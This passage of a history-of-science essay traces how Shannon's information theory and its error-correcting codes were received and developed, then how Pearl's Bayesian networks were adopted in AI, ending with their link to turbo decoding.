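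The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that a sender can achieve by adjusting how often to use each symbol. The simplest noisy example is the binary symmetric channel, which carries 0s and 1s and flips each digit independently with the same probability, say 0.11. Whatever the sender does, the noise contributes the same uncertainty, −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89, which is almost exactly 0.5 bit. The entropy of the output is highest, at 1 bit, when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.5, or about 0.5 bit per use.

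### Random coding and the noisy-channel theorem

The obvious defence against noise is repetition. If the sender transmits each bit three times over this channel and the receiver takes the majority, the result is wrong when at least two of the three copies flip, which has probability 3(0.11)²(0.89) + (0.11)³, or about 3.4 per cent. The sender then conveys only one third of a bit per use. Five copies cut the error to 1.1 per cent at a rate of one fifth, and seven cut it to 0.4 per cent at a rate of one seventh. Before Shannon, engineers commonly believed that errors could be made to vanish only if the rate of transmission also fell towards zero.

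Shannon proved them wrong. At any fixed rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the sender wishes, but no code can do this at a rate above capacity. His method was to choose codes at random. The argument runs as follows for the channel above at a rate of 0.4.

1. The sender groups 1,000 uses of the channel into a block. The noise flips about 110 digits in a typical block, and it flips more than 140 in fewer than one block in 500.
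2. The sender makes a list of 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, one for each possible message of 400 bits. Each codeword is a string of 1,000 digits produced by tossing a fair coin. The receiver has the same list.
3. When a block arrives, the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from it in at most 140 places. The true codeword nearly always qualifies.
4. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and fewer than 2⁵⁸⁵ of them lie within 140 places of the received block. Any one of the other codewords falls among them with a probability below 2⁻⁴¹⁵. Since there are 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, the chance that any wrong one qualifies is below 2⁻¹⁵, or about one in 30,000.
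5. Averaged over all the lists that coin tosses could produce, the receiver therefore errs in fewer than one block in 500. At least one list must do as well as the average.

Repetition would use 1,200 digits to send the same 400 bits and would leave about 13 of them wrong. Longer blocks make the random code's errors even rarer at the same rate. The same kind of counting gives the maximum rate. Each codeword has about 2⁵⁰⁰ likely versions after noise, so the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings have room for only about 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords whose likely versions don't overlap, which is a rate of 0.5.

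The argument also proves that almost every random code is good, but it gives no usable code. A receiver using the list in the example would have to search 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shannon admitted that nobody had explicitly described a series of codes that approaches the ideal, except in trivial and limiting cases.

### What engineers made of it by 1953

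The founding paper met a need that researchers had already recognised. Varshney's *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* lists half a dozen who had seen by the late 1940s that engineers needed a theory relating transmission rate, bandwidth, noise and reliability. Economists, by contrast, had been asking a different question from the one Nash answered.

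Norbert Wiener, Donald MacKay and Dennis Gabor each had a rival theory of information, but Shannon's quickly became dominant. Shannon's theory included earlier work as a special case. In 1928 Ralph Hartley had measured the information in a message of N symbols from an alphabet of S symbols as N log S, and entropy gives the same answer when all symbols are equally likely and independent. In September 1950, two years after Shannon's paper, the British engineer Colin Cherry presented a history of the field at a Royal Society symposium. The published version, *History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951), describes Wiener's and Shannon's work as a logical extension of Hartley's.

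Varshney recounts that the Institute of Radio Engineers set up a professional group on information theory in May 1951. The Institute's national convention in March 1952 had three technical sessions on the subject, and a symposium in New York that October had five more.

The theory also produced new results. In 1950 Stephen Rice described two encoding schemes whose rates approach the ideal as signals grow longer. In 1952 David Huffman, in a project for Robert Fano's class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a procedure that constructs the best possible code for any source with finitely many symbols. For Shannon's four letters, it gives the 1.75-digit code above. Ernest Kretzmer of Bell Laboratories measured the statistics of television pictures to estimate how much capacity broadcasters could save.

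Some engineers privately thought the theory too abstract to be useful, and the coding theorist Robert McEliece wrote in 1977 that even specialists could not see what Shannon's results meant. John Costas of General Electric warned in 1952 that the complexity of the equipment would restrict the use of elaborate codes. Edgar Gilbert of Bell Laboratories objected that Shannon had only shown the average error to be small, so some telephone numbers might still often be transmitted incorrectly.

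By 1953, engineers widely used the theory to measure communication systems but hardly used it to design equipment. Having a measure was valuable in itself. Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's electronics laboratory, compared engineers before the theory with petroleum engineers who had no unit like the gallon. Within communication engineering, the evidence available in 1953 included a general limit theorem, the recovery of Hartley's measure, an optimal method for one half of the subject and rapidly growing interest. All of this correctly suggested that the theory was fruitful, so the claim that it proved itself only late is wrong about the theory, though partly right about noisy-channel codes.

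### Doob's review and the missing rigour

Mathematicians were slower to recognize the value of Shannon's paper. In February 1949 Joseph Doob, a leading American probability theorist, reviewed it in *Mathematical Reviews* and wrote that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". *Mathematical Intentions, Honorable and Otherwise*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, portrays the review as a dismissal and quotes Shannon's complaint, nearly forty years later, that Doob had not read the paper carefully.

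The full text of Doob's review, which the American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* reproduces, is milder than its reputation. Doob spends almost all of it summarising the definitions and theorems, and he does not call any of them false. His specific complaint is that one result about continuous distributions concerns a class that Shannon had not clearly specified. He also calls the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical. Shannon had already acknowledged taking occasional liberties with limiting processes, which he said could be justified in all cases of practical interest.

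Others filled the gaps over the following decade. In 1953 Brockway McMillan, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, explained and partly criticized Shannon's models in a mathematical journal. Some mathematicians still wondered whether random codes were properly codes. In 1957 Jacob Wolfowitz of Cornell proved a coding theorem about the probability of error for any individual word, which also dealt with Gilbert's worry about averages. The information theorist Sergio Verdú later said that essentially everything Shannon claimed was true, and that his paper was weak mainly in its converses, the proofs that nobody can beat a limit. In 1963 Doob, by then president of the American Mathematical Society, introduced Shannon as the society's Gibbs Lecturer.

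Doob was a competent judge, and he was right that the proofs were incomplete. His remark concerned acceptance, meaning whether the theorems had been established to a mathematician's standard. He offered no opinion on whether the subject deserved work, so anyone who took the review as advice against pursuit would have misread it. The gaps gave mathematicians problems to work on, although few of them noticed before the mid-1950s. In 1966 Gilbert wrote that mathematicians had found the paper "a gold mine of statistical and combinatorial problems".

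### Half a century of codes

Shannon's paper contained one efficient code for a noisy channel, found by his colleague Richard Hamming. It works on blocks of seven digits, X₁ to X₇, four of which carry the message. The sender chooses the other three so that each of these sums is even:

- X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + X₇
- X₂ + X₃ + X₆ + X₇
- X₁ + X₃ + X₅ + X₇

The receiver recalculates the sums and writes 1 for each odd one and 0 for each even one. The result, read as a binary number, is the position of the error. If the noise flips X₆, the first two sums are odd and the third is even, which gives 110, or six. If the noise leaves each block intact or flips exactly one digit, with all eight possibilities equally likely, the capacity is 4/7 and this code achieves it. On the binary symmetric channel with error rate 0.11, the noise flips two or more digits in about 17 per cent of blocks, and the receiver decodes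 those blocks wrongly. No code with a rate of 4/7 could be reliable on that channel, since its capacity is only 0.5.

Engineers usually compare codes by how much signal power each needs per bit on a radio-like channel with steady random noise. They give the gap between that figure and Shannon's minimum in decibels, where 3 decibels is about a factor of two. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, put the gap at 7.8 decibels for uncoded transmission with one error in 100,000 bits.

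Early codes did little to narrow the gap. The Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay soon published a famous code that protects 12 message bits with 11 extra digits. With the simple decoders of the time, it saved 2.3 decibels of power. But Shannon's minimum is also about 1.7 decibels lower at Golay's slower rate, so the gap shrank by only about 0.6 decibels.

| Scheme | Gap to Shannon's limit (decibels) | Power needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
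|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Golay's code, simple decoder | about 7.2 | about 5.2 |
| Turbo codes, 1993 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Irregular version of Gallager's codes, in simulation | 0.04 | 1.01 |

Algebra dominated coding theory for its first two decades. Researchers looked for codes whose codewords differ from one another in as many places as possible. According to Costello and Forney, this approach failed to reach the Shannon limit for two main reasons. Algebraic decoders rounded each received signal to 0 or 1, which lost information worth 2 to 3 decibels. An exhaustive search for the best codeword also takes a number of steps that doubles with every added message bit.

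Robert Gallager found a way round both problems with low-density parity-check codes, which he proposed in his 1960 doctoral dissertation at MIT and a 1962 paper. These codes use sums like Hamming's, but with very long blocks and only a few digits in each sum. The decoder starts with a probability for each digit, based on the received signal. It then uses each sum to revise the probability of each digit in it, given the probabilities of the others, and repeats this many times. Because the sums are short, the work in each round grows only in proportion to the length of the block. The main danger is that evidence about a digit passes through a loop of sums back to the same digit and is counted again as if it were new. G. David Forney, speaking to MIT News, compared this to hearing a rumour repeatedly from the same people, and said that Gallager's trick was to make such loops rare.

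Coding theorists largely forgot this work for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney find the neglect easy to understand in the 1960s and 1970s, when the codes were much too complex for the available technology. They find it harder to explain why it lasted until the mid-1990s. Michael Tanner generalised the codes in 1981 and pointed out that the decoder would suit large integrated circuits well, but coding theorists ignored his paper too. In 1965 it would have been right to say that nobody could build Gallager's decoder, but hardly anyone checked whether this was still true after computers had improved.

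The breakthrough came from elsewhere in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference. Turbo codes encode the same data with two simple codes, scrambling the order of the bits in between, and two decoders then pass their estimates back and forth. TU Berlin's *References & Further Reading* puts their performance within 0.5 decibels of the Shannon limit. According to *Reviewing Next-Generation Error Correction Codes*, an article in the trade magazine TV Technology, many experts at the conference laughed. They had some reason to be suspicious, since even a later, simpler family of codes that came only within about 1.5 decibels of the limit was better than anything known before 1993.

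Soon afterwards researchers trained in computer science and physics, among them Daniel Spielman and David MacKay, rediscovered Gallager's codes. Other researchers found that the codes work better if some digits take part in many more sums than the rest. One design with this change came within 0.04 decibels of the limit in simulation, using blocks of ten million digits. Turbo decoding and Gallager's decoding method also both turned out to be forms of belief propagation, an algorithm for Bayesian networks.

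By 2006 engineers had written turbo codes into standards for third-generation mobile phones and deep-space links, and Gallager's codes into standards for satellite television and fast Ethernet. In 2009, 61 years after Shannon's theorem, Erdal Arıkan proved that his polar codes, which are quick to encode and decode, achieve capacity on a class of channels that includes the binary symmetric one. For most of that time, engineers knew from the theorem that better codes existed and how much better they could be, which gave them a good reason to keep looking. Without it, coding theorists in the early 1950s could not have known whether it was possible to improve on Golay's code by the remaining 7 or so decibels.

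### The bandwagon

While mathematicians were still deciding whether information theory was sound, others were calling it one of the great ideas of the century. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine suggested that peace and security might depend more on it than on demonstrations of Einstein's equation. *TMI*, a chapter of *A Mind at Play*, reports that Shannon read a draft and asked for a much more modest opening, since communication theory was "not in the same league with relativity and quantum mechanics", but *Fortune* kept the grand claims. Scientists wrote about birdsong as communication in the presence of noise, and some invoked the theory because the name helped them get funding. In 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' information theory group asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

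Shannon answered in a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956), and wrote that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He argued that its basic results were aimed in a very specific direction, which was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful there eventually, and thought some results were already promising. But he insisted that translating words into a new domain could not establish an application. For example, the claim that people sometimes behave like ideal decoders has to be tested experimentally in many situations. He also told his own colleagues to publish less and criticise their work harder.

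Shannon had reason to think that some extensions would work, because he had made one himself. In 1948 he estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 per cent redundant, based on patterns over stretches of about eight letters. In 1951 he refined such estimates by asking people to guess the next letter of a sentence from the letters before it. This work on the statistics of language stayed close to the theory's original purpose, since a telegraph company could save time by exploiting the redundancy. It had no bearing on what sentences mean. Cherry stated in 1951 that meaning lies outside the theory. Fano blamed the confusion on the name, which suggests a theory about information when the subject is its transmission.

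Psychologists were among the keenest to borrow information theory. In 1952 W. E. Hick applied it to the time people take to choose among several responses, and at first the average time seemed to increase linearly with the entropy of the stimuli. George Miller's 1956 article on the number seven discussed limits on memory and on judgements such as the pitch of a tone. Someone who can reliably tell apart only seven tones conveys at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, per judgement, and it was natural to interpret this as the capacity of a channel inside the head. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories who admired Shannon, wrote in 1961 that much of this literature was "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks, 2016).

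Boden, in *Information and Cognitive Science*, thinks that information theory did a good deal to get cognitive science started but contributed very little once the field existed. She credits it with giving psychologists who doubted behaviourism licence to theorise about abstract things such as mental structures. This was a real benefit, but it did not come from the theorems.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce attended MIT's seminar on information theory in the early 1950s. In 2003 he explained why so little of the theory had lasted in psychology. One reason, which he took from the psychologist Donald Laming, is that capacity describes what a sender can achieve by coding very long strings of signals together, whereas an experimenter usually presents one stimulus at a time. Laming had built an elaborate information-theoretic account of reaction times in 1968 and later declared the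 idea hopeless.

Luce thought a more important difficulty was that entropy depends only on a list of probabilities, so it stays the same if those probabilities are attached to different symbols. This doesn't matter in communication engineering, but the stimuli in a psychological experiment are not interchangeable. Tones, for example, have an order and lie at measurable distances from one another, and these distances affect how people judge them. Luce and his colleagues found that successive responses were strongly correlated when the tones were close together and almost uncorrelated when they were far apart. No quantity calculated from the probabilities alone can represent that. Luce allowed one exception, for experiments with only two stimuli, where such structure largely disappears.

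His verdict may not be final. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, the abstract of a 2020 workshop on human decision-making, counts Hick's work among the early successes and presents newer models built on information theory. It also explains the decline somewhat differently, stressing how hard it was to measure people's sense of uncertainty and to connect it with how good or bad the outcomes are.

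### Telling the domains apart in the 1950s

Someone assessing information theory early could have compared each proposed use with the conditions of the coding theorem, all of which were in print in 1948. The sender must be free to choose the code. Sender and receiver must be able to wait while a long block goes through. The probabilities must be stable enough to calculate with, and nothing about the messages except their probabilities can matter. A long-distance data link meets all of these conditions. A person judging the pitch of a single tone has no code to choose and no block to wait for, and how far apart the tones are in pitch matters.

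The comparison also holds within engineering, which suggests that it reflects more than a difference between engineers and psychologists. In 1955 Arthur Horton and Earle Vaughn of Bell Laboratories studied how to send messages of about ten decimal digits over telephone lines. They found that no code had much advantage over another at that length, so the theory was of no use to them.

Applied too strictly, the test would have excluded good work. A researcher who uses entropy only to describe a probability distribution doesn't need the conditions about codes and blocks to hold, and Luce himself thought the theory was flourishing in biology, physics and statistics. The judge would have had to ask which part of the framework a proposal relied on. Shannon's guessing experiments used only the definition of entropy, while claims about the mind's channel capacity relied on the theorem for credibility.

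Even then, the judge could have predicted trouble but could not have been sure of failure. Hick's straight line was a real regularity in early data, and nobody could have deduced from the 1948 paper that it would break down. Finding that out took further experiments, as Shannon had said it would.

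## Bayesian networks: a probabilistic method adopted against resistance

Communication engineers had been waiting for something like Shannon's theory, but most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 1980s thought they could do without probability. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks in the mid-1980s and set them out in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. He had won over much of the field well before he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2011.

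### Ten numbers instead of thirty-one

David Heckerman, who built medical diagnosis programs at Stanford University in the 1980s, explains the idea with a story about a burglar alarm in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an article he wrote in the early 1990s. Mr Holmes is away from home when his neighbour Dr Watson calls to say that Holmes's alarm is sounding. Watson likes practical jokes, but Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the alarm too. Earthquakes can also set it off.

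A Bayesian network for this story has five variables, each true or false. Arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, and from the alarm to each neighbour's call. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

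| Variable | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | 0.01 with neither cause, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.96 with both |
| Watson's call | 0.4 without the alarm, 0.8 with it |
| Gibbons's call | 0.04 without the alarm, 0.4 with it |

The table contains ten numbers. Five true-or-false variables can combine in 32 ways, and since the 32 probabilities add up to one, a complete list needs 31 numbers. The network makes do with ten because

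P(b, e, a, w, g) = P(b) P(e) P(a | b, e) P(w | a) P(g | a).

In general, the joint probability is the product of the probabilities of each variable given its parents. For any distribution, the joint probability equals the product of each variable's probability given all the variables before it in a list. If the list puts causes before effects, the network's arrows allow all the earlier variables except the parents to be dropped. If Holmes already knows whether the alarm rang, for example, learning about a burglary would not change his estimate of how likely Watson was to call.

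The saving grows quickly with the size of the network. Charniak, in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, gives a network of ten variables that needs 21 numbers instead of 1,023. He also points out that any probabilities entered in the tables define exactly one joint distribution. Probabilities specified without this structure can contradict one another. For instance, if P(a | b) is 0.7, P(b | a) is 0.3 and P(b) is 0.5, then P(a) would have to be about 1.17.

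The arrows alone also show which variables are independent given some evidence. The test for this, called d-separation, examines each variable on every path between two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction.

- Where the arrows run straight through a variable, as from burglary through alarm to a call, or fan out from it, as from alarm to the two calls, the path is open until someone observes that variable.
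- Where two arrows meet at a variable, as burglary and earthquake do at the alarm, the path is closed until someone observes that variable or one of its effects.

Two variables are independent given the evidence if every path between them has at least one closed point, whatever numbers the tables contain. So burglary and earthquake are independent until somebody hears the alarm or receives a call about it.

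Once the alarm has sounded, evidence for one cause lowers the probability of the other, an effect called explaining away. Suppose a simpler alarm sounds exactly when at least one of two independent causes occurs, and each cause has a probability of 1 per cent. The alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. When it does, each cause has a probability of 0.01 ÷ 0.0199, or about 50 per cent. If Holmes then learns that one cause occurred, the alarm is no longer evidence for the other, and the probability of the other falls back to 1 per cent.

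### Passing messages

In the 1980s Pearl and his colleague Jin Kim found a fast way to calculate such probabilities in networks where only one path joins any two variables. In such a network, each variable separates the evidence above it from the evidence below it, so

P(x | all evidence) is proportional to P(x | evidence above) × P(evidence below | x).

A program calculates short lists of numbers, called messages, and passes them along the arrows in both directions. In Holmes's case the calculation runs as follows.

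1. Watson's call is twice as likely if the alarm rang (0.8 against 0.4), and Gibbons's call is ten times as likely (0.4 against 0.04). The messages to the alarm multiply to 20 to 1.
2. The message from earthquake to alarm is its probability, 0.0003.
3. From these and the alarm's own table, the program finds that both calls would come with probability 0.305 if there had been a burglary and 0.019 if there had not. The message to burglary is therefore about 16 to 1.
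4. Burglary started at 0.01 per cent, so it rises to about 0.16 per cent.

Now suppose the radio reports an earthquake, and the probability of such a report is 0.9 if there was an earthquake and 0.0002 if there wasn't. The probability of an earthquake rises to 57 per cent. The message to burglary drops to about 6 to 1, so the probability of a burglary falls to 0.06 per cent. That is still above its starting point, because an earthquake sets off this alarm only one time in five.

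The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of variables, provided none has many parents. If the network contains a loop, however, the same evidence can reach a variable by two routes and be counted twice. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an exact method for any network, now usually called the junction-tree method.

1. Link any two parents that share a child, and drop the arrowheads.
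2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Find the cliques, the largest groups in which every variable has a link to every other.
4. Arrange the cliques in a tree, so that any variable two cliques share also appears in every clique between them, and pass messages from clique to clique.

Suppose A points to B and C, which both point to D. The cliques are {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. The message between them gives a value for each combination of B and C, which avoids counting evidence twice. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the clique. A clique of ten true-or-false variables already has 1,024.

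Gregory Cooper, then at Stanford, proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. His result appeared as a report in 1987 and in a journal in 1990. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes the toss of a fair coin, and a final variable is true exactly when the formula holds. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true only if some assignment makes the formula true. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve a problem for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Charniak reported that some networks with only tens of variables took too long in practice, while others with thousands were manageable.

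### Why AI researchers avoided probability

The approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of the period in *Communications of the ACM*. Researchers wrote programs that applied logical rules to statements that were true or false. Such rules alone were not enough for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, because most medical rules, for example, have exceptions.

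Probability seemed to offer only two options. One was a complete joint distribution, which needed impossibly many numbers. The other, which researchers called "idiot Bayes", assumed that a patient can have only one of the listed diseases and that symptoms are independent once the disease is known. These assumptions made the arithmetic easy but were often false. The objection to probability was reasonable in 1975, when nobody in AI had a practical representation between these extremes.

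Bayesian networks had to compete with several existing methods of handling uncertainty. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised certainty factors in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. An expert gave each rule a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. Dempster–Shafer theory lets evidence support a set of hypotheses, such as "one of these two diseases", without dividing that support between them. Fuzzy logic gives degrees of truth to statements with vague terms, such as "the patient is tall", which is a different problem from not knowing whether a precise statement is true. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 2013) compares the usability of these methods with that of simplified probability, linear regression and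 the scheme in PROSPECTOR, another expert system.

If two rules with positive certainty factors CF₁ and CF₂ support the same conclusion, their combined factor is CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁CF₂. The factors multiply along a chain of rules. In Holmes's case, Watson's call has a factor of 0.5 for the alarm and Gibbons's has 0.9, which combine to 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the two calls together support burglary to degree 0.94.

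In 1986 Heckerman proved that these formulas were a form of probability. Let λ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For supporting evidence, set CF = (λ − 1)/λ, so that 1 − CF = 1/λ. By Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, and multiplying them gives exactly the formula for combining two rules. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2, Gibbons's 0.9 to 10, and the combined 0.95 to 20, just as in the network. The final 0.94 corresponds to about 17, close to the network's 16. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a chapter in a 1984 book on MYCIN, had already related the method to Bayes' theorem under an assumption of independence.

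The translation showed that certainty factors combine two rules correctly only if the rules' evidence is independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With more than two possible diseases, these assumptions are stronger than the "idiot Bayes" assumption the method was meant to avoid. Rodney Johnson proved in 1986 that with three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, consistent updating under these assumptions is possible only if at most one observation bears on each hypothesis.

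The earthquake example shows how the error arises. Heckerman adds a rule from the newscast to the earthquake and another from the earthquake to the alarm. These raise belief in the alarm, and the existing rule from the alarm to burglary then raises belief in a burglary too. The factor for burglary rises from 0.94 to about 0.99, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 80, when the ratio should have fallen to about 6. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary doesn't help, because it would lower belief in a burglary even if nobody had reported an alarm. A logical rule holds no matter how one learned its premise or what else one knows, but an uncertain rule may not.

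### Comparisons on real diagnoses

Some researchers thought the choice of method hardly mattered in large practical systems. Heckerman had evidence against this from Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases. As evidence that pathologists needed this help, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, cite a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas in which, for certain diseases, experts changed as many as 65 per cent of general pathologists' diagnoses.

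The Pathfinder team first used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory. They then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling their expert, who tried several cases and exclaimed that the program was now "fantastic". *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) describes in full the formal comparison that followed in 1988. A pathology resident recorded what she saw in 26 cases, two of which Heckerman later dropped. Three methods then ranked 51 diseases using the same expert's probabilities, and the expert rated each ranking without knowing which method had produced it. Heckerman also estimated how much each method's errors would harm a patient, in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

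| Method | Expert's rating out of 10 | Best available diagnosis, out of 24 cases | Harm from errors (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes, with independent symptoms | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Likelihood ratios, related to certainty factors | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive version of Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The naive Dempster–Shafer method did far worse, with extra harm equal to about a 1 in 100 chance of death. But this version was developed by people who, by Heckerman's own account, knew little about uncertain reasoning, and it ignored evidence against a disease, so the result is weak evidence of how the theory performs when experts apply it. Simple Bayes beat the method related to certainty factors only on the expert's ratings, at a significance level of 0.07, and the two did equally well on harm. The same expert had also supplied the probabilities. Heckerman warned against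 extending the results to other fields.

The comparison also tested "idiot Bayes" rather than a Bayesian network. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two on 53 cases. Idiot Bayes treated all features as independent given the disease, while the network represented their dependencies. For example, in some diseases a tissue section with abundant follicles is much more likely to show damage to the channels between them. Nathwani, the project's expert, again rated the results blind. The network scored about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.007). It was better by more than 1.5 points in 12 cases and worse by that margin in three.

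In only three of the 12 cases did the gain come directly from observed features that depended on one another. In five more, the network helped because Nathwani gave better probabilities when he could consider one feature at a time, given another. Some of the improvement was unrelated to the network, because he had learned more about certain features after building the simpler version. The network took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the simpler version, and contained 74,854 probabilities, of which he had to supply 13,736. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the benefit was worth the extra work.

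A critic could still ask whether an expert's guesses belong in such a calculation. Charniak cites a study in which doctors' estimates came close to data collected later, except that the doctors were too quick to call things impossible. That mistake is serious because multiplying by zero rules out a disease whatever the other evidence. Stanford's *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* attributes misdiagnosis in 10 per cent of cases to probabilities wrongly set to zero.

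Tests on artificial problems with known answers gave independent reason to doubt some of the established methods. *The empirical accuracy of uncertain inference models* reports that, over a broad range of problems, some well-known methods did only about as well as simple linear regression, and often much worse.

### From specialists to the textbook

In 1991 Charniak wrote that Bayesian networks were as important to a large share of AI researchers working on uncertainty as the main method of automated proof was to those working on logic. Yet he said the ideas "have not spread much beyond the research community responsible for them". He attributed this to their difficulty and wrote his article to make them easier to understand.

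The framework's uptake in that year was unimpressive, but other evidence was more favourable. Researchers had exact methods of calculation and at least two software packages. They had applied networks to robot navigation and story understanding as well as medicine. Heckerman had derived the main rival's central formula from probability theory and shown where the rival went wrong. Cooper's theorem was the most serious warning, but it concerned the worst case, and the Pathfinder network showed that a useful system could avoid that case. The early evidence justified pursuing the framework, though the direct comparisons were small and came from people who favoured probability.

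The case also shows that researchers can keep rejecting a method after their reasons for rejecting it no longer apply. AI researchers had rejected probability because it needed either too many numbers or false assumptions, and Bayesian networks removed that dilemma. Coding theorists made a similar mistake with Gallager's codes.

Researchers adopted the probabilistic approach quickly after 1991. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, said that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps had taken it up "within just a few years". Russell was not neutral, since he and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which gave special attention to probabilistic methods. But the book appeared in 1995, only seven years after Pearl's, and soon became the standard undergraduate text around the world. Pearl received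 the Turing Award in 2011, when the approach was already well established.

Pearl's framework was only one reason AI adopted probabilistic methods. Investors and companies lost faith in expert systems in the late 1980s, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. This left room for new approaches. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group had used hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of unseen states through noisy observations, to recognise speech since the 1970s. By about 1992, statistical methods were mainstream in language processing. Nobody could have predicted the collapse in funding for rival approaches by examining Bayesian networks in 1988.

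### Sewall Wright's earlier diagrams

Heckerman names several independent inventors of the network representation, the earliest being the American geneticist Sewall Wright. In 1921 Wright published a method called path analysis, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow's coefficient is the change in the effect, in standard deviations, when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay fixed. Wright calculated the correlation between two variables by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding the products. If A affects B with a coefficient of 0.5 and B affects C with 0.6, A and C have a correlation of 0.3.

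Wright excluded any path on which two arrows point into the same variable, so two independent causes of one effect have no correlation. Pearl's d-separation includes the same rule and also covers cases in which someone observes the effect.

Henry Niles attacked path analysis in the journal *Genetics* in 1922, arguing that causation is nothing more than perfect correlation, and Wright replied the following year. Animal breeders and population geneticists used the method, but it had little following elsewhere until sociologists took it up in the 1960s. Most statisticians and social scientists went about forty years without a method that could have helped them.

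The diagrams alone therefore cannot explain Pearl's faster success. Wright's method described linear relations among measured quantities and divided a correlation among its causes. Pearl's networks could represent any joint probability distribution, and message passing used them to revise beliefs as evidence arrived. Pearl also had computers and an audience of programmers who needed such a method. A judge in 1926 looking for a workable method would have found one in path analysis, but it suited geneticists much better than anyone else.

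### An unexpected link with turbo codes

Pearl designed message passing for reasoning programs. In the mid-1990s, coding theorists discovered that they had been using it without knowing. David MacKay and Radford Neal first noticed that Gallager's decoder from the early 1960s was a case of it. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, then showed that the decoder for the turbo codes of 1993 was another.

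McEliece and colleagues treated decoding as a kind of diagnosis. In their Bayesian network, the message bits are hidden causes, the two sets of extra digits that the turbo encoder produces are their effects, and the noisy received signals are the symptoms. Applying Pearl's rules to this network one step at a time gave the turbo decoding algorithm.

The match is surprising because Pearl had proved his method exact only for networks without loops. This network has loops because both sets of extra digits depend on the same message bits. The junction-tree method was impractical because for the original turbo codes it would have needed a clique of 16,384 variables. McEliece and colleagues could not explain why the decoder worked so well, and they cited cases in which it did not converge. They predicted that general theorems about message passing in networks with loops remained to be discovered.

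This is a clear case of unexpected unification, because Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima had built turbo codes without Pearl's theory, and Pearl had not had error-correcting codes in mind. The link gave coding theorists a routine way to derive decoders for other codes and AI researchers a reason to try message passing on networks where they had no proof that it would work.

McEliece and colleagues submitted their paper in September 1996, eight years after Pearl's book and a year after Russell and Norvig's textbook. That was too late for it to count as an early indicator or to explain why AI researchers adopted the framework. A smaller unification was possible much earlier. The standard method of calculation for hidden Markov models, which two groups had published in 1966, is also a special case of message passing, on a network without loops, so Pearl's proof covers it. Someone who knew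 both subjects could have seen this in 1988, but researchers in the two fields had worked independently.

### After neural networks

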